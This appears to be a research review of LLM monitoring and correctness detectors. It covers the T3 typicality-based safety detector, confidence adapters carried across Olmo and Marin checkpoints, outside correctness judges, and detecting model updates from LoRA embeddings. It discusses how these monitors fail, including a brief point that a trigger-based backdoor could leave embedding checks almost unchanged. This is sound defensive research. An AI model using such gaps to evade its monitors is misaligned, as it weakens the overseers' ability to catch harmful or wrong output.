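*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as OOD detection. Its detector, T3, trains only on safe text and flags text that looks atypical. It uses no adapter. Three frozen embedding models turn each text into vectors, and T3 computes four statistics from each model's vectors. Two measure whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe reference text, and of how many. The other two measure whether safe texts fall within the new text's neighbourhood. A simple density model or a one-class classifier, fitted to these 12 numbers for safe text, gives the final score.

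The FPR95 figures that Ganguly and colleagues report for T3 are probably the share of harmful prompts it misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. They define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, one version of T3 has an FPR95 of 22.17%, which is 133 of the toxic prompts but not a whole number of the safe ones. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the figure of 4.35% is exactly two attacks.

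On this reading, the one-class version missed 2% of the offensive posts in OffensEval, 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 88% of those in XSTest. XSTest is harder because its harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance on one model's embeddings did much worse, and on AdvBench it ranked harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order more often than not (AUROC 0.27). Feng and colleagues got useful results from the same distance only with activations from a guard trained on safe and unsafe labels.

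T3 may also depend on receiving many test texts at once, because it sets the size of a new text's neighbourhood from the other texts in the test batch. Without the two statistics that use this neighbourhood, FPR95 rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A benchmark supplies hundreds of harmful prompts of one kind, but a deployed monitor might receive one among thousands of harmless prompts, and that prompt's neighbourhood could be quite different.

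Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works almost equally well in more than 14 languages after training on safe English text. But the foreign-language prompts in these tests were all harmful, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar language would also score well on them. The Swahili result from MOOD shows that this is a real possibility. Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, but only after fitting it to 3,500 prompts of the same kind, so the novelty was known in advance, as it was with the 20 Swahili conversations.

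Typicality helps little when safe and harmful texts share their subject and style. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate the preferred replies in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones, and every method they tested, including T3, did no better than chance. The MOOD guards caught about 90% of familiar unsafe replies to prompts from the same dataset, but that test used newly written replies with clearer differences in harm. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen for unusual text and a model that can reason about intent to judge borderline cases.

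## What happens to a detector when the model changes

Researchers usually fit a detector to one version of a model and test it on the same version, but operators change their models. A hospital might fine-tune its medical model again on new exam questions or switch to a newer model. Refitting a distance detector is easy, because the developer only has to run the training questions through the new version. Refitting a correctness adapter requires newly graded answers, so an operator may be tempted to keep the old adapter.

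### A judge trained on another version's answers

The same mismatch arises without any update when a developer combines a task adapter with a ready-made detector adapter. Greenewald and colleagues describe training their certainty adapter as teaching it what the base model knows and doesn't know, but a task adapter changes which questions the model answers correctly. Suppose the base model gets 50% of surgery questions right and the task adapter raises this to 80%. The certainty adapter may still rate most surgery answers at about 50%. A hospital that withholds every answer rated below 60% would then withhold most of its surgery answers, even though 80% of them are right.

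The operator could switch the task adapter off before running the judge. The judge would then work on the same weights as in training, but it would have to rate answers that the base model might never have given. With both adapters on, each adapted layer computes

$$h = Wx + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}}x + B_{\text{det}}A_{\text{det}}x$$

and the detector's matrices receive inputs x that differ from those in training. Greenewald and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

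*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* provides the closest evidence. It applies confidence adapters trained on early checkpoints of a model, which are copies saved partway through training, to later checkpoints. The paper calls a confidence score persistently calibrated if it stays accurate without new grades as the model's knowledge changes.

### Moving an adapter to a later checkpoint

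The models were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Marin 8B, all of which have public checkpoints from pretraining. For Olmo 3, the researchers trained adapters on checkpoints 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them on checkpoints at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three. Each checkpoint answered about 5,000 training questions from TriviaQA or from the quiz show Jeopardy, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

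The model changed a great deal over this period. Olmo 3 7B answered 51.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly at the 10% checkpoint and 65.6% at the end. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was only 0.37, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Even so, an adapter trained on the 10% checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model itself. This result is less encouraging for an operator with an old detector than it looks, because a much cruder method also does well. The researchers used an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to score later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. This method uses no information from the later model or its answers, but its AUROC was at least 0.80 in every test. It works because a question that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next.

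### Knowledge contrast sets

To remove this advantage, the researchers test on a knowledge contrast set, which contains only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. For example, an early version of the medical model might answer the nerve question with "ulnar" and a later version with "radial". A detector that responds only to the question's difficulty gives both answers the same confidence, so it cannot rank the right one higher, and its AUROC over the whole contrast set is 0.5.

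The confidences need an adjustment before the researchers can score them. If two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right, exactly one of them is right on 32% of questions, and on those questions each is right half the time. A confidence of 80% was accurate over all questions but looks far too high on this subset. The researchers therefore convert confidences p₁ and p₂ into the chance that the first answer is the right one, given that exactly one of them is:

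$$\tilde p_1=\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

For the nerve question, suppose the early version has 60% confidence in "ulnar" and the later version has 80% confidence in "radial". The chance that only "ulnar" is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the chance that only "radial" is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives 27% for "ulnar" and 73% for "radial". If both versions had 80% confidence, each answer would get 50%.

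The formula treats the two checkpoints as independent, even though one was derived from the other. The researchers argue that this matters less when the checkpoints give different answers. They also fitted a conversion to the test data instead of assuming independence, and reached the same conclusions.

### Results on Jeopardy

The table gives AUROCs on Jeopardy, first over all questions and then on the contrast sets. Self-consistency needs no training. It searches for the ten most probable answers, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the probability of the largest group as the confidence. "Early" and "later" refer to the checkpoints that supplied an adapter's training data.

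| Detector | Marin 8B, all | Marin 8B, contrast | Olmo 3 7B, all | Olmo 3 7B, contrast | Olmo 3 32B, all | Olmo 3 32B, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.633 | 0.549 | 0.653 |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.893 | 0.754 |
| Early adapter, moved to the later model | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.757 |
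| Early adapter, left on the early model | 0.877 | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.805 | 0.866 | 0.764 |
| Later adapter | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.888 | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.840 |

On Marin, self-consistency almost matches the later adapter over all questions (AUROC 0.886 against 0.890) but falls well behind on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). An operator who checked only the AUROC over all questions would miss the larger gap. Recalibrating self-consistency with graded answers from early checkpoints made its calibration error over all questions very small but hardly changed its contrast-set AUROC.

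The contrast-set AUROCs overstate how well the detectors work because later checkpoints answer more questions correctly. On Marin's contrast sets, the later checkpoint is right on nearly three-quarters of the questions, so the rule in the first row scores 0.735 without any information about individual answers. Self-consistency scores only 0.025 higher. The researchers therefore also report a balanced measure, which gives equal weight to questions where the later checkpoint improved and questions where it got worse. Expressed as the share of answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, this measure on Marin is 67% for self-consistency, 70% for the moved early adapter and 73% for the later adapter, compared with 50% for guessing. So even an adapter trained on the later checkpoints detects changes in knowledge only moderately well.

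The fourth row, where the early model and its adapter rate the later model's answers, may be the most useful for an operator. On Marin this works much better than moving the adapter, and on the contrast sets it also works better than the later adapter. The early model got many of these questions wrong, but different models tend to make different mistakes, and it may still rate the right answer as more plausible than another model's wrong one. Across the three models and both datasets, leaving the adapter on the early model gave a higher contrast-set AUROC than moving it in three of six cases.

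The comparison also separates the two causes of mismatch, outdated grades and changed activations. On Marin, the moved adapter had an ECE of 12.9%, compared with less than 5% for the same adapter on the early model, judging the same answers. Only the underlying weights differed, so the changed activations must account for most of the error. This suggests trying the judge with the task adapter switched off, but that extrapolates from one model, and Olmo 3 7B did slightly better with the moved adapter.

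### Training on several checkpoints

Most of these adapters did worse when trained on a single checkpoint. When trained on only the last of Marin's early checkpoints, the moved adapter had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.562 on Jeopardy and 0.642 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.759 and 0.806 when trained on all the early checkpoints. The gains from using all the early checkpoints were much smaller for Olmo 3 32B, and Olmo 3 7B had no gain on TriviaQA (0.750 against 0.748).

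The researchers attribute most of the benefit to training across several sets of weights, which should discourage an adapter from relying on features peculiar to one set. To test this, they trained one adapter across the later checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B using a single checkpoint's answers, and a separate adapter for each checkpoint using answers pooled from all the checkpoints. On Jeopardy, both approaches matched full multi-checkpoint training on the balanced measure, so extra data alone could explain the result there. Either way, an operator who has graded answers from past versions should train on all of them.

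A detector's good score on the current version of a model is weak evidence that it will work on the next version. In one experiment, researchers trained an adapter on two checkpoints, using correct grades for the earlier one and random grades for the later one. The adapter's performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not drop on the earlier one. Many adapters can therefore do equally well on one version, and we can't tell from tests on that version which of them will keep working on the next.

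Using an adapter on an earlier version of the model is riskier than using it on a later one. An adapter trained on the finished Olmo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint, compared with 0.860 for an adapter trained at that checkpoint. The researchers suggest that features which form early tend to persist, while an adapter trained later may rely on features that hadn't formed by the earlier checkpoint. These figures come from one model and one random seed. If the pattern holds for ordinary updates, an operator who rolls a model back to an earlier version should roll the detector back too.

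New grades also help mainly on the kind of question they came from. The researchers applied their TriviaQA adapters to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For Olmo 3 7B, the early and later adapters both had an AUROC of 0.805 over all questions. The contrast-set AUROC was 0.680 for the early adapter and 0.691 for the later one, compared with 0.748 and 0.795 on TriviaQA. A hospital that retrained its detector on general trivia after an update might gain little on medical questions.

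### Whether a model knows more about its own errors

If a model had no special information about its own errors, an operator could avoid the problem by using a separate judge that doesn't use the model's internals. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models have almost no such information. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. When they also supplied the models' answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers.

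They then trained a generalized correctness model, a rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. It judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for an adapter trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The generalized model trained on about eight times as many graded answers, which may explain part of its lead. Its performance on models outside its training data is more relevant to updates. It scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.853 for an adapter trained on that model's answers, and on Qwen3-32B it scored the same as the adapter trained on that model's answers.

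Changing the dataset caused more problems than changing the model. After training on MMLU, the generalized model ranked TriviaQA answers as well as an adapter trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the adapter. Recalibrating the generalized model on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 3.1%.

An update could still mislead the judge slightly. Its input includes the name of the model that wrote the answer, so it can learn that model's strengths and weaknesses. If the operator updates the model but keeps the name, the judge will apply what it learned about the old version to the new one. The harm would probably be small, because removing the name from the input of a judge that received only the chosen option lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

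Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, dispute the wider conclusion. They trained linear probes on three similarly sized models' activations for each question, and used each model's probes to predict whether that model and the others would answer correctly. Over all questions, a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than another model's did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

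This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of self-knowledge. The outside probe learned to use signs of the other model's success, and on these questions those signs are misleading by construction. Still, if neither model had private information, the probes should have done about equally well. The advantage also appears on facts but not in mathematics, which fits the idea that each model remembers different facts.

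*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* extends the dispute to changes in a single model. It tests the generalized model from Xiao and colleagues on the paper's contrast sets, giving that model only the question and the answer. The table shows results on TriviaQA. The last three columns use the balanced measure, again as the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | AUROC, generalized | AUROC, later adapter | Balanced, generalized | Balanced, moved early adapter | Balanced, later adapter |
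|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.808 | 0.795 | 72% | 67% | 69% |
| Marin 8B | 0.704 | 0.840 | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.727 | 0.827 | 67% | 64% | 69% |

The researchers conclude that a fixed outside judge cannot match a detector trained on the model as that model improves. The judge, Qwen3-8B, does well on Olmo 3 7B because it can answer many of the questions itself, but it falls behind on the two stronger models, where it can answer fewer. AUROC overstates this gap because the judge cannot identify which checkpoint wrote an answer, so it cannot benefit from the later checkpoint usually being right. On the balanced measure, the judge scores only about three percentage points below the later adapter on the stronger models, and it scores above the moved early adapter on all three models.

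On Jeopardy, the moved early adapter did better than the outside judge on the two stronger models, so neither is a safe choice everywhere. Xiao and colleagues seem to be right that outside information is enough for most questions. The remaining disagreement is about the questions on which versions differ, which made up about 12% of Jeopardy questions for the Marin pairs in the test. An operator who replaces a model with a much better one will probably need a better judge too.

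### From pretraining to fine-tuning

All of these checkpoints come from pretraining, and none of the experiments here involved training a confidence adapter on one version of a fine-tuned model and using it on another. Fine-tuning with LoRA trains far fewer weights on far less text, so it may disturb an old detector less. But it concentrates the change on the subject the operator cares about. A medical task adapter could change the answers to a large share of medical questions but very few general trivia questions, so a test on trivia would miss most of the damage.

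Fine-tuning can also change the form of the answers, whereas the pretraining tests used short factual answers and the same kind of prompt at every checkpoint. A detector that has learned to associate hesitant wording with errors could fail after fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every question in one confident sentence.

### Noticing that a model has changed

Because an adapter's activations are sensitive to further training, they can also be useful for detecting model updates. A hospital that rents its medical model may want to know when the provider updates it, because prompts and thresholds that suited the old version may fail on the new one. Salimbeni and colleagues propose sending the model the same questions at intervals and checking whether the LoRA embeddings have changed.

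In one experiment, a medical model after 500 fine-tuning steps served as version 0, and Mahalanobis distance was fitted to its embeddings of MedMCQA questions. The experiment measured how well this distance separated version 0's embeddings from those produced for MedMCQA questions at later steps. LoRA embeddings were much more sensitive to the change than last-layer activations, which exceeded an AUROC of 0.8 only after 1,000 further steps, or 32,000 more training questions at 32 per step.

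Such a shift would make an OOD detector fitted to the old version less reliable. If the old and new distances followed bell curves of equal width and the AUROC between them were 0.8, the false alarm rate on familiar questions would rise from 5% to about 32%, even though the hospital's questions had not changed. The hospital would have to recompute the mean, the covariance and the threshold.

Salimbeni and colleagues point out that comparing hashes of the weights (short codes computed from them) shows only whether the weights have changed, while the distance shows by how much. But a large distance may not mean a large change in behaviour. Since trained A matrices stay close to their random starting values, retraining the adapter from a different random start could change every entry of Ax even if the model gave nearly the same answers.

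The model's answers can also change without any change in the LoRA embeddings. This happens when the last layer's B matrices change, because Ax in that layer depends on the layer's input. A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger, could also leave the embeddings of ordinary exam questions almost unchanged.

The hospital could detect an update by saving each question's embedding and comparing it directly with the new one. Any difference larger than rounding error would reveal a change, even one too small to detect from the distance between two groups of embeddings. Both checks depend on the provider, which has to return the LoRA embeddings with each answer and could return saved ones from the old version. Neither check shows whether the new version is better or worse at medicine. To find out, the hospital has to grade a sample of the new version's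 answers, and it can use the same grades to recalibrate its correctness adapter.
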